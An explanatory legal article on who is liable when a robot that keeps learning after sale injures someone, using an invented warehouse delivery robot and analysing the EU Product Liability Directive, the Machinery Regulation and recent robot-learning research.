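# Who is responsible for harm caused by a robot that keeps learning after it is sold

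## What changes when a robot keeps learning after it is sold?

Product liability law governs who pays when a product injures someone, and product safety law sets out what a maker must show before selling a product. Both developed around goods such as kettles, lifts and cars, which, apart from wear, behave much the same on the day of an accident as on the day of sale. Some robots are different because their software keeps adjusting their behaviour while they work. Post-deployment learning is any change in a robot's learned behaviour, made from data, after the robot is sold or put to use.

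People mostly used the older term "self-learning" for machines that learn during training, before anyone deploys them, according to a footnote in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)64* (February 2020). A robot described as self-learning may therefore be the product of a great deal of machine learning but never change after it reaches the customer.

### The example robot

In an invented example, a company makes wheeled delivery robots and sells one to a warehouse, where it carries crates from the shelves to the packing stations. On the day of sale, it keeps about 1 metre between its body and any person. Its software scores each delivery by how long it took and adjusts the robot's driving to improve the score. Swinging wide around a worker takes an extra second or two, so after five months the robot passes people at 0.4 metres. One afternoon it passes a technician who has come to service the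 building's lift. The crate on top sticks out far enough to hit the technician and break their wrist, though it would have missed at 1 metre.

Nothing in the robot had broken. No engineer had set the distance to 0.4 metres, and nobody at the warehouse had asked for it. Somebody at the warehouse had loaded the crate badly, however, which gives the maker another party to blame. The technician had bought nothing from the maker and did not work for the warehouse.

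The example has two variants, and they differ in which part of the robot did the learning.

In variant A, the learned part is the route planner, the software that picks the robot's path and speed. The stopping function is separate and does not change. A scanner covers a zone directly ahead of the robot and cuts the motors when anything enters it. The technician stood to one side, outside the zone, so the stop did not trigger, and it would not have triggered on the day of sale either.

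In variant B, the software that detects people and triggers the stop is the part that learns. When new, it stopped the robot whenever a person came within about a metre. Over five months it adjusted to thousands of close passes that ended without contact, and by the time the technician arrived it let the robot come as close as 0.4 metres to a person.

The wrist is broken in both cases, but the distinction matters legally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, would call the stop a safety function, meaning a function that serves to remove or reduce a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A route planner does not appear to be one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, makes the distinction more precise for that Act. A component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent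 or mitigate risks to people or property, and the preamble excludes systems whose sole purpose is to optimise performance.

That may not settle the matter in favor of the maker in variant A, because the Act's definition of a "safety component" also covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people. Whether the planner malfunctioned is debatable, since it did what its makers built it to do and delivered crates faster.

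### Four ways to arrive at 0.4 metres

The story so far leaves out how the robot learned, and therefore who contributed to what it learned. There are four cases to distinguish, and in one of them the accident could not have happened this way.

A locked model is a trained model whose parameters, the numbers that are set during training and determine its output, do not change in use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, developed much of this vocabulary for medical software in a 2019 discussion paper. The paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A robot with a locked planner and no other way of learning would still pass people at 1 metre in month five.

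The agency also split adaptation into two stages. In the learning stage, the algorithm works out from new data how its behaviour should change. In the updating stage, the new version goes into use. Between the two stages, somebody can look at what the software has learned and reject it. The remaining cases differ mainly in how long this interval lasts and who can intervene during it.

When the maker retrains the robot, the company gathers data, trains a new model on its own computers, tests it and sends it out as a software update. Each version is locked while it runs, so the robot's behaviour changes in steps, on dates the maker can look up.

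In on-device learning, a robot changes its own parameters or stored memory where it works. A change in memory alone can alter its behavior. A robot may run a neural network that never changes and still keep a growing record of how long each aisle took to cross. If it plans from that record, it will drive differently in the spring than it did in the autumn. With on-device learning, an update can follow the learning within seconds. The advantage is that the robot adapts to local conditions. The FDA gave the examples of software that adapts to the patients of one area or to the preferences of one physician. A warehouse robot would adapt to its own aisles and rush hours, so two identical robots sold on the same day to different warehouses will come to behave differently.

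In fleet learning, data from many robots train a new model that then goes to all of them. *Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) argues that this kind of sharing could make self-driving cars safer. A car's programmers cannot know that one stretch of road is unusually slippery, or that teenagers race on a certain street, and under conventional product liability law nobody could hold the manufacturer liable for leaving such facts out. Cars that discover these facts and pass them on to other cars would have fewer accidents, so the paper favors liability rules that reward manufacturers for building such cars. Learning can therefore prevent harm as well as cause it, which the example robot does not show. A robot that cannot learn keeps whatever mistakes it left the factory with. But if the manufacturer misses a bad habit that a robot learned in one warehouse, fleet learning may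 spread it to every customer.

The table gives the usual position in each case. Contracts and technical design can shift it.

| | Who chooses the data | Who can inspect the result | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked model | The maker, before sale | The maker and any outside assessor, before sale | Nobody needs to; a different behaviour takes a new version |
| Model retrained by the maker | The maker | The maker, before each release | The maker, by sending out the earlier version again |
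| On-device learning | Nobody item by item; the workplace supplies the data and the maker wrote the learning rule | Whoever can read the robot's memory, which includes the maker only if the robot sends it back | Whoever can reset the robot, to its factory state or to a saved copy if one exists |
| Fleet learning | The maker selects from what customers' sites produce | The maker, before distribution; a customer sees its own data at most | The maker, for the whole fleet; removing one site's influence usually means training again |

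On-device learning differs from the other cases because, unless the maker built in a checkpoint, nobody had examined the version of the software that injured the technician before the injury. A warehouse manager who sensibly resets the robot that evening may erase the only copy of the behaviour that a court will later want to examine. Some robots already on sale learn in use. Real products can also combine the cases, for instance with a fleet-trained model that each robot then adjusts on site.

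### Compensation after harm, conditions before sale

The example robot is subject to both certification and liability rules. Under certification rules, the maker may sell the robot only after showing that it meets safety requirements. After the injury, the technician can claim money from whoever is liable.

Negligence is the oldest and most general ground of liability. The injured person must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. The technician might argue that a careful maker would have set a minimum passing distance that the robot's learning could not reduce. The technician might also argue that the warehouse was negligent because its staff had watched the robot brush past them for weeks and reported nothing. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, which is hard to establish for a new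 kind of machine.

Strict liability does not depend on proving that anyone was careless. European lawmakers adopted it for defective products in 1985 and have kept it. In the preamble to the European Union's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), they call liability without fault the "sole means" of fairly sharing the risks of modern technological production. The current, corrected text is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), or Product Liability Directive. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 Directive.

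Under the European Union's strict liability rules, the injured person must still prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between them. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the robot was defective rather than whether the maker was careless. In the EU, a product is broadly defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. American claimants can allege a defect in the design, a defect in the manufacture of the particular unit, or a failure to warn, as the litigator Ian Stewart explains in a 2026 article for CLM, an association of claims and litigation professionals.

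Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the legal safety requirements that apply to it. The maker often does this alone, but for some products an outside organisation must do it. In the EU, such an organisation is called a notified body and must be authorised by a member state. The summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of machinery that need outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. This description seems to fit variant B much better than variant A, so a maker's decision about which part of the robot may learn can also determine who has to check it.

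The AI Act calls the robot's maker a provider and the warehouse a deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, except for private non-professional use. Since the July 2026 amendment, most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply directly to machinery, and the European Union is to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead. The two terms are still useful for distinguishing the companies.

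Conformity assessment and damages awards cannot replace each other, because an assessment does not compensate an injured person and an award comes too late to keep an unsafe robot out of the warehouse. The assessor has to predict from test results whether the robot will be safe, while the court knows what went wrong and has to decide whether anyone is liable.

### A product fixed at the moment of sale

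Both routes assume that a product normally leaves its manufacturer's control when it is placed on the market, as the preamble to the European Union's new Directive states. Mondaq's *New And Emerging Technologies Challenging Existing Product Liability Rules* explains that under the 1985 Directive, a court judging whether a product was defective had to consider the time when the producer put it into circulation. A maker could escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen later. This is reasonable for most goods, since a kettle company can answer for the kettles it ships but has no say in what happens to them afterwards. The law firm Slaughter and May's *New product liability rules for AI?* describes the resulting framework as based on defects that exist in static products at the time of sale.

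In the technician's claim, the maker will say that the robot kept 1 metre from people when it left the factory, so whatever was wrong with it came later. The technician will answer that the robot was defective from the start because it could shrink that distance with nothing to stop it at a safe value. They agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the product was a way of driving or a device for learning new ways of driving.

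Stewart, in the CLM article, finds the same problem in American law. If a robot's decision-making changes after purchase, it is unclear which "design" the injured person should challenge. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias observed, in a passage that Guerra and colleagues quote, that the rules by which such machines act "are not fixed during the production process". He concluded that sometimes nobody has enough control to be responsible, though this is contested. The new Directive is closer to the technician's position, since courts applying it must take account of a product's ability to keep learning.

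Learning can also make a robot's certification out of date. The example robot kept 1 metre away when it was assessed, but by month five it no longer did. The FDA has described a similar problem with medical devices, writing that the traditional approach to regulating them "was not designed for adaptive" technologies, whose output for a given input may differ from the output the agency originally cleared.

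Lawmakers foresaw that products change after sale, and they usually address this through the concept of a substantial modification, a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. Each statute has its own test. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation both exclude changes that the provider or manufacturer foresaw or planned, which gives makers a strong reason to plan changes in advance.

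The concept of modification works well when a warehouse bolts a lifting arm onto a robot, because the change has a date and somebody who made it. A change that comes from on-device learning may have neither. The example robot lost 60 centimetres of clearance in five months, or about 4 millimetres a day if the gap shrank evenly. No one standing in the aisle would have noticed a day's change or called it a modification.

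## Which robots learn in use today, and how can learning make them dangerous?

Most robots at work today do not learn in use, and few change the way the example robot does, by a few millimetres a day with nobody involved. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots that improve after deployment, reports that developers typically train a humanoid's models in advance and then freeze them. When robots do learn from their work, the training usually happens on computers elsewhere, and the robots receive the result as a new software version.

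### Learning from customers' sites

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes Scanford, a wheeled robot with an arm that spent two weeks photographing bookshelves in Stanford University's East Asia Library. It read the titles and call numbers with a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and produces text. After each scanning session, software compared the model's readings with the library's catalogue and kept those that matched closely enough. The researchers then retrained the model on everything kept so far, which took one to seven hours on a single processor, and used the new version for the next session. The model's score at identifying books rose from 32.0% to 71.8%.

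The robot improved only at reading. The researchers had programmed the heights to which the arm moved, and the robot used a hand-coded method based on laser measurements to stay in the middle of the aisle, so nothing it learned could change how it drove.

Physical Intelligence supplies other companies' robots with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and control the robot's movements. According to Physical Intelligence (2026), robots from the company Weave fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and robots from the company Ultra pack online orders in warehouses. When a robot gets stuck, a remote worker steps in. Physical Intelligence trains later models on data from these sites, and the updates arrive with each new generation of the model. Weave compared two versions of one model, only one of which had Weave's data in its basic training. By the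 companies' own figures, that version had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps and needed 50% fewer interventions per load.

Customers are now taking over part of this work. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets them upload data, retrain a model, test it on their own robots and run it over the internet. The company also said it can quickly update the underlying models. A warehouse robot may therefore change because the customer retrained it or because the supplier replaced the model underlying the customer's version. Each company may approve only its own part.

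### Fleets and faster updates

Updates come much more often in experimental fleets. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 16 two-armed robots restock groceries, brew tea, mix cocktails, make juice and pack shoes. The robots sent their attempts to a central computer, which kept retraining one shared model and sent out a new version every 50 training steps. Each robot switched to the latest version after finishing an attempt. People could take over when a robot went wrong, but the published algorithm has no step for approving a version before release. After four hours, the model averaged 0.95 out of 1 across the eight tasks. It scored 0.91 on the four long tasks, compared with 0.79 for the same method before the fleet began contributing data.

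*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a similar loop with up to 96 robots. The success rate for packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. During this stage of training, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. Robots on the same job can run different versions at the same time, so anyone investigating an injury will need to find out which version the robot was running.

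These methods can change a robot's behaviour a great deal in a short time. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the success rate on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. A busy delivery robot might make that many trips in a day or two. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a slower cycle for robots in long-term use, in which developers retrain offline, validate the result and only then release it to the robots.

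### Learning on the robot

In November 2025 the Chinese company AgiBot announced that its robots could learn new skills on the factory floor within tens of minutes and then complete every task during long periods of operation (*AgiBot Achieves First Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*). The Robot Report described the site as a pilot production line run with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer. AgiBot's wording suggests that most of the learning happens when workers set up a line or switch it to another product, and that the robot's behaviour is meant to stay stable afterwards.

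The closest match to the example robot comes from Skylark Labs, a company that develops robots for defence and other hazardous work. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) describe a system whose neural networks stop changing once they leave the laboratory. When the robot succeeds at a slightly unfamiliar version of a known task, such as grasping an object that is further away than usual, it stores a record of what it did and reuses it in similar scenes. Success on a stream of such variations rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. The system checks whether it succeeded without an operator, and the researchers designed each update to fit within one cycle of the robot's controller, a small fraction of a second. That is too fast for a person to approve each update, so at most someone can approve the rule by which the robot decides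 what to store.

*VLRLA* (2026) does something similar by feeding the history of earlier attempts and rewards into a model whose parameters never change. A maker could truthfully call the model in either system locked, even though the robot is learning.

Home humanoids are further behind. 1X's NEO is on sale for about $20,000, but an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 钟 (2026), in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级*, explains that the company plans to get into homes early with remote workers as backup, collect data there, and make the robot more autonomous over time. Here too, the maker would presumably do the retraining.

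So nearly all the learning that reaches customers today is periodic retraining, done mostly by the maker or its model supplier and increasingly by the customer. True on-device learning is found mainly in research and pilot projects. A version of the example robot that learns on the device is therefore a little ahead of the market, while a retrained or fleet-trained version would be fairly ordinary.

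### A reward that leaves out safety

Reinforcement learning adjusts a robot's behaviour to increase a number, the reward, which the designers define. Training doesn't penalise anything the reward leaves out. In the fleet that Wang and colleagues trained, the reward was 1 if an attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A robot that slammed the freezer door would receive the same reward as one that closed it gently, provided the groceries ended up in the right place. Wang and colleagues reported that their robots succeeded more often and finished sooner than a model trained only on human demonstrations.

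Some robots are rewarded directly for speed. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) presents a training method called Recap, which the company has used to train robots to make espresso, fold laundry in a home and assemble boxes for a chocolate factory. The robot receives a small fixed penalty for every moment it spends on a task and a large one for a failed attempt. After training on experience gathered on the robot, the number of successful espresso drinks per hour and the success rate both more than doubled. Nobody reported that the robot had become dangerous, but a delivery robot with the same kind of reward could endanger people in its way as it learns to go faster.

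Suppose the example robot loses 1 point per second and 600 points for a failed delivery, and that passing a person closely saves 1.5 seconds. Suppose also that wide passes never fail, while a fraction *p* of close ones do. A close pass then loses 600*p* points on average and saves 1.5 points, so it scores better whenever *p* is below 1.5/600, or one in 400. Training would favour close passes even if one in every 500 knocked somebody down. Raising the penalty to 60,000 points only lowers the threshold to one in 40,000.

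That calculation favors the designers because it assumes that hitting a person is recorded as a failure. The crate that broke the technician's wrist may well have reached the packing station on time, and if it did, the robot's software recorded a successful delivery.

### Forgetting

When engineers train a neural network on something new, they change parameters that may also support its older skills. The network can lose an ability that nobody thought to test again. Singh and colleagues measured this in simulation by teaching a series of tasks and then retesting the earlier ones. Performance on the earlier tasks fell by 11.4 percentage points with LoRA, a common technique that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. It fell by 0.5 points with the researchers' own system, which adds records without changing the network. Several of the researchers work for the company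 that developed the system, so they had an interest in the result, but forgetting of this kind is a long-standing problem in machine learning.

An average loss of 11 points doesn't show which abilities got worse. Folding towels less neatly after an update is a nuisance, but a robot may also become worse at noticing a person on a ladder, which is a hazard, even as its delivery times improve. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing self-improving systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing a safety-critical ability. They also argue that some forgetting is necessary, because a robot whose surroundings change has to drop habits that no longer suit its surroundings. A maker therefore has to decide which abilities the robot must never lose, and test for those.

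### Lessons that do not travel

A robot's training data describe the places and people they were collected from. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports on tests by Figure, a Californian company, in 30 homes that were new to its humanoids. The robots completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels or making beds. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The tests show how much a robot's performance depends on what its training data cover, but they are not evidence of harm from later learning, because neither version was learning in those homes.

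Scanford had a smaller version of the problem within a single library. One day in the second week, the shelves were three levels high instead of the usual seven, and people had to intervene 12 times. The researchers suspect that the low shelves made the laser readings noisier. The trouble was in the hand-written navigation, which suggests that methods tuned to one kind of aisle can work poorly in another whether or not they involve learning.

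Fleet learning can spread a habit from a workplace where it is harmless to one where it is dangerous. Passing staff at 0.4 metres might be tolerable in a warehouse where they all wear bright vests and keep to marked lanes, but it is dangerous in a building where visiting technicians kneel beside lift doors. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports a success rate of 98.3% on two robots that were new to the model, but these were the same type of robot doing the same tasks, so the result is poor evidence of how the model would perform in a different workplace.

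### Robots that train on their own behaviour

A robot that learns from its work produces its own training data. Its behavior determines which situations it meets, and those situations shape its later behavior. Physical Intelligence warns that a model trained only to copy its past actions would keep making the same mistakes.

The 96-robot system avoids the crudest form of this by copying only successes, and it uses failures to choose which successes to practise more. Across five tasks, the average failure rate fell from 19.0% to 2.7%. But copying a success also means copying everything the robot did on the way to it. If 99 of 100 close passes end in a delivery, the training data includes 99 examples in which passing closely worked.

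The system also keeps only a rolling window of recent successes. With such a window, the example robot would lose its records of the wide passes it made in its first weeks, and after a few months its data might contain no pass at a distance of 1 metre. Each round of training would start from slightly closer passes than the one before.

Accidents are too rare to correct the drift. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that deployed robots very rarely meet new situations worth learning from, since they must already perform well to be deployed. The essay is about collecting data efficiently, but its point also applies to safety. A delivery robot's records will include thousands of uneventful passes and perhaps no injuries, and unless somebody measures clearance, a near miss looks the same as any other trip.

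In the library, the catalogue kept the feedback loop in check because it was independent of the model. The labels came from the model's own readings, but the software discarded those that disagreed with the catalogue, and each retraining started from the original model instead of the latest one. A warehouse has no such record of safe distances unless the maker writes one. The EU AI Act has a rule on feedback loops.

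### Bad and hostile teaching

People teach robots by demonstrating a task, taking over when something goes wrong, or marking an attempt as good or bad. Training often treats these lessons as correct. Recap, for example, counts every correction by a human operator as good behaviour, although its developers acknowledge that operators do not always choose the best action.

Even people who try to teach a robot well make many mistakes. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, six people remotely operated the robots on the same tasks the robots later performed alone. They succeeded in about 75% of attempts at packing the phone and about 72% at a task that involved plugging in a charger. Developers can filter out failed demonstrations, but a successful demonstration may still be careless. A supervisor in a hurry may mark a delivery as good because the crate arrived, without seeing how it got there.

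People need no technical skill to mistrain a robot deliberately. Workers irritated by the robot's caution could wave it on each time it stops, until it stops less often. Someone who wants it withdrawn could step in front of it all day until it hardly moves. Where customers can retrain a model with their own data, a customer that cares only about speed could supply recordings of fast, close driving, and the maker's software might be unable to tell these from honest demonstrations.

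### What this means for the two variants

In variant A, where the route planner learns, the reward and the feedback loop are enough to explain the accident. The stopping function, though unchanged, also protected people less well than before. Its zone covered only the space ahead, which was adequate until the robot stopped keeping 1 metre away from people at its sides and began to brush past them.

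The planner also sets the robot's speed, so learning could make the stop less effective even for somebody directly in front of the robot. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that has learned to travel at 1.5 metres per second instead of 1 needs 2.25 times the distance to brake. A zone that was long enough when the robot was sold may then be too short. An assessor who checks only whether the safety function has changed would miss both problems.

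Another problem with Variant B, where the stopping function learns, is that a stop that prevents an injury looks the same in the records as an unnecessary one, because both appear as a delay with no contact. If the robot carries on and the person steps aside, the record shows no contact and no delay. Training on such records will therefore make the robot stop less readily unless the designers add some other incentive to stop.

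Forgetting also matters more in variant B, because the robot may lose its ability to detect people. After five months among the same staff, its detector has trained mostly on upright workers who know to step aside, and very little on visitors such as the technician.

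## When is the maker liable in the European Union for what its product learned?

The European Union's Product Liability Directive starts to apply on 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under it, and for now we can only work out how it treats a learning robot from its text. The articles are binding. The recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them. Only one article mentions learning. Most of what lawmakers wrote about it is in the recitals, so some of the technician's best arguments rest on text that is not binding.

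A maker can be liable for learned behaviour if the robot was defective on the day of sale because its design allowed it to learn something dangerous, or if it became defective later while the maker still controlled its software. The technician needs to show only one of these.

### The robot and its software

Article 4(1) of the new Directive expressly includes software as a product, a point lawyers had disputed for years under the 1985 Directive. Under recital 13, it doesn't matter how the software is supplied. A route planner is a product whether it is stored in the robot, runs on a remote server or is rented by the warehouse each month. The planner's developer is also a manufacturer, so a company that supplies models to robot makers may be liable alongside them. The new Directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, but a robot maker that builds such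 software into its product is liable for the software's defects.

A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions and the maker controls it. The lawmakers' example is live traffic data for a navigation system. A server that sends each robot the locations of blocked aisles would probably qualify. An internet connection does not count, although a robot that becomes dangerous when it loses its connection can be defective.

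The technician can claim medical costs, lost income and, if national law allows it, compensation for pain. If the collision broke the technician's phone, the maker must pay for that too, even if the technician used it partly for work. The warehouse cannot use the Directive to recover the value of the crate's contents, because the Directive gives a right to compensation only to natural persons and excludes property used only for professional purposes.

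### What the public may expect of a machine that learns

The defect test in Article 7(1) is based on the expectations of the public at large, so it does not matter that the technician had never seen such a robot before or that the warehouse staff had got used to it brushing past them.

Article 7(2) lists nine circumstances that a court must take into account. Point (c) is the effect of any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features after sale. This point alone favours neither side, since learning may make a robot safer and a court could count that in the maker's favour. Recital 32 favours the injured person. Under it, the public may legitimately expect a product's software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a maker that builds in "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is liable for the resulting injuries.

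Taken literally, the recital would make the maker liable whenever a robot hurt somebody by behaving in a way nobody expected, even if nobody could have designed it better. That is hard to reconcile with Article 7(1), which still requires a defect. A more cautious reading is that unexpected behaviour does not in itself excuse the maker. The maker of the example robot cannot escape liability by showing that none of its engineers expected the passing distance to fall to 0.4 metres.

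Blaming the badly loaded crate is unlikely to help the maker much either. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which under recital 31 includes predictable carelessness, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. Warehouse staff in a hurry will sometimes load a crate crookedly. A warning in the manual that the robot may learn to pass people more closely would not be enough, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. But an update that restores the 1-metre distance after the accident does not by itself prove that the earlier version was defective.

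In variant B, where the stopping function learns, the technician has a further argument. When the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The lawmakers had smoke alarms in mind, but software is also a product in its own right, so the rule seems to cover software that is meant to stop the robot for people and no longer does.

Recital 30 also allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The lawmakers tied this idea to products with especially high safety expectations, such as life-sustaining medical devices. If courts apply it to robots, it will suit a fleet of robots that all run one model. It fits on-device learning less well, because two robots from the same production line may drive quite differently after a few months. Proof that one passes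 people too closely is then poor evidence about the other, though proof of a design flaw they share, such as having no minimum passing distance, would apply to both.

### Which kinds of learning count

Izquierdo Grau, a Spanish civil lawyer, provides the most detailed study of these provisions in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (2026). He argues that point (c) should apply to generative AI, which he describes as systems that keep learning from their environment, but not to systems whose behaviour stays the same once they are on the market.

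The second half of this is sensible, but "generative AI" is the wrong label. It usually means models that produce text, images or other content, and most of these have fixed parameters while people use them. The example robot's route planner produces no such content, but it learns every day. A court that relied on the label would apply the provision to a chatbot that never changes and not to the robot that broke the technician's wrist. The article itself covers "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features", whatever the technology. That wording is wide enough to include the Skylark Labs system, in which the neural networks are frozen and the robot learns by adding to its memory.

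Izquierdo Grau also sorts defective learning into three kinds: inaccurate or outdated data, an algorithm that fails to follow the user's instructions, and poor performance of a newly learned function. He argues that the maker or the AI provider could have corrected the fault in each case, so it is right to concentrate liability on the maker. The example robot does not fit neatly into any of the three, because its records were accurate, its planner acted as the reward specified, and carrying crates was not a new function. The fault was an omission in the reward. His conclusion still holds for this robot, because the maker wrote the reward and could have changed it.

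### How safe is safe enough?

The Directive gives no figure or formula for how close is too close. Izquierdo Grau reports two benchmarks proposed by other scholars. María Luisa Atienza Navarro would compare the product with a human doing the same job and ask whether the ability to learn substantially reduces the risk. Inmaculada Herbosa Martínez and Susana Navas Navarro would call the product defective if the maker could have avoided or reduced the unpredictable behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative.

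The two benchmarks can give opposite answers. Suppose, using invented figures, that workers pushing trolleys injure someone once in 100,000 trips, the example robot at 0.4 metres does so once in 400,000, and the same robot with a fixed minimum distance of 1 metre would do so once in 2 million. The robot injures people a quarter as often as the workers do, so by the human benchmark it is probably not defective. But it injures people five times as often as it would with the minimum distance, which would add a second or two to each encounter, so by the alternative-design benchmark it probably is defective. If a robot were more dangerous than a human but nobody knew how to build a safer one, the human benchmark would be the stricter of the two.

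Recital 32 fits the reasonable-alternative benchmark better than the human one, because it concerns whether the software's design prevents hazardous behaviour. A better safety record than a tired human's is also a weak answer to someone whose injury one line of code would have prevented. However, the reasonable-alternative benchmark resembles negligence. Strict liability is supposed to spare the injured person an argument about what the maker should have done, and looking for reasonable alternatives brings back part of that argument. The human benchmark avoids this problem, but when robots learn on-device, an average over a thousand of them may hide the one that learned to drive badly. Article 7 requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so they will probably treat both comparisons as evidence rather than as rules.

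### The maker's control

Under Article 7(2)(e), a court normally judges the robot as it was when the maker placed it on the market. If the maker kept control of it afterwards, the court judges it as it was when it left the maker's control.

Article 4(5) defines manufacturer's control broadly. A maker has control if it supplies or integrates a component, including a software update, or modifies the product, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing any of these. It also has control if it can supply updates, itself or through another company. Under Recital 19 this ability is enough, so a maker that could update the robot but never has is still in control, although the Directive does not oblige it to send updates. Consent is narrower, because a maker does not consent to another company's software merely by leaving it technically possible to install, recommending certain brands, or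 failing to forbid it.

Nearly all robots that now learn from customers' sites would meet this definition, because updates deliver what has been learned to them. Robots that learn on the device can usually receive updates too, if only for routine repairs.

The maker of the example robot could still update it in month five, so the robot had not left the maker's control when it hit the technician. The Directive does not specify which moment counts in that situation. The day of the accident is the sensible choice, and on that day the robot was passing people at 0.4 metres. A maker that supports its robots for eight years may therefore have to meet what the public expects in the eighth year. Gerhard Wagner, a German law professor whom Izquierdo Grau cites, would apply this later date only to software and judge hardware as it was when sold. On his view, a court would judge the wheel bearings as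 they left the factory and the route planner as it was on the day of the accident.

### Defective from the start, or only later

The maker's obvious defence is that the defect probably arose after the sale, and Article 11(1)(c) still allows that defence. The maker in the example has good evidence for it, since the robot kept 1 metre from people when it was new.

If the court accepts the technician's answer that the defect was the missing limit, the defence fails on the facts, because the limit was already missing when the robot left the factory. A brake line that will corrode through in five months is defective on the day of sale, even though the car still stops properly. This argument does not depend on the maker's control and is also available under the 1985 Directive. Its weakness is that the court must accept that a robot was defective while it was driving safely. The maker will reply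 that the customer paid for a robot that improves with use, and that most such robots never hurt anybody.

The technician can instead concede the point and argue that the robot became defective during those five months. Under Article 11(2), the maker loses the defence if the defect is due to software, a related digital service, a lack of updates needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification, provided that the cause was within the maker's control. Recital 50 mentions machine-learning algorithms alongside updates and upgrades.

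If the maker retrained the model, or trained it on data from the whole fleet, it has little to argue, because it sent out the version that caused the harm. With on-device learning, the robot produced that version in the warehouse, so the maker may argue that it neither supplied nor authorised the new parameters. This argument is weak, because the maker supplied the algorithm that produced them, and recital 50 covers defects that arise later as a result of such algorithms. The maker could also have sent an update that restored the original passing distance. Recital 51 discusses missing updates mainly in connection with cybersecurity, but the article covers any update needed to maintain safety. If the robot had been reporting its passing distances to the maker's servers, the missing update would be a second ground for removing the defence.

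The technician should find it easier to prove that the robot was defective in variant B, but when the defect arose is answered the same way as in variant A. In both variants, the maker cannot rely on the defence as long as it can still update the robot, whether the product is seen as a way of driving or as a device for learning new ways of driving.

### A robot that the maker can no longer update

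Suppose the maker shut down its update service at the end of month two. If the distance had been shrinking evenly, the robot was then passing people at 0.76 metres. The accident happened in month five, when the distance was 0.4 metres.

A court would now judge the robot as it was at the end of month two, and 0.76 metres may well have been acceptable. The maker will say that the defect arose in the following three months, when it no longer had control. The definition of control leaves it unclear whether Article 11(2) still removes the defence.

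The technician can argue that the maker integrated the planner into the robot, which counts as control under Article 4(5). Recital 50 supports this, because it treats software as within the maker's control if the maker supplied it. On this reading, the maker never loses control of its own software, even after the last server is switched off. The maker can reply that control must end at some point. Article 7(2)(e) refers to the moment when a product leaves the maker's control, and a product with built-in software would never reach that moment if the original installation counted as control forever. The stated reason for the exception is also that digital technology lets makers exercise control after the sale, which this maker could no longer do. The maker's reading seems better, but a court could reasonably adopt the technician's.

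If the maker is right, the technician has to argue instead that the design was defective from the start. That argument is still strong, because a robot that keeps learning when no one can correct it any more is arguably more dangerous in design than one whose maker can step in. A company that removed the update channel to escape liability would strengthen that argument. It would do better to stop the learning when it stops the updates, so that the robot stays at 0.76 metres.

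If a warehouse keeps its robots off the internet, the maker may still be able to supply updates on a memory stick, and that ability is enough for control. If the maker issues an update that restores the 1-metre distance and the warehouse never installs it, recital 51 protects the maker from a claim that it failed to provide one, but does not clearly protect it from a claim that the software already in the robot was dangerous.

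### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Article 11(1)(e) provides a separate development-risk defence. A maker is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the maker placed the product on the market or during the period in which the product was within its control.

A maker of learning robots can still plead development risk under point (e) of Article 11(1) of the Directive, including for behaviour that the robot learned after sale. Some law firms' summaries state that makers cannot use this defence for software within their control, but the exception in Article 11(2) applies only to point (c), the defence that the defect arose later.

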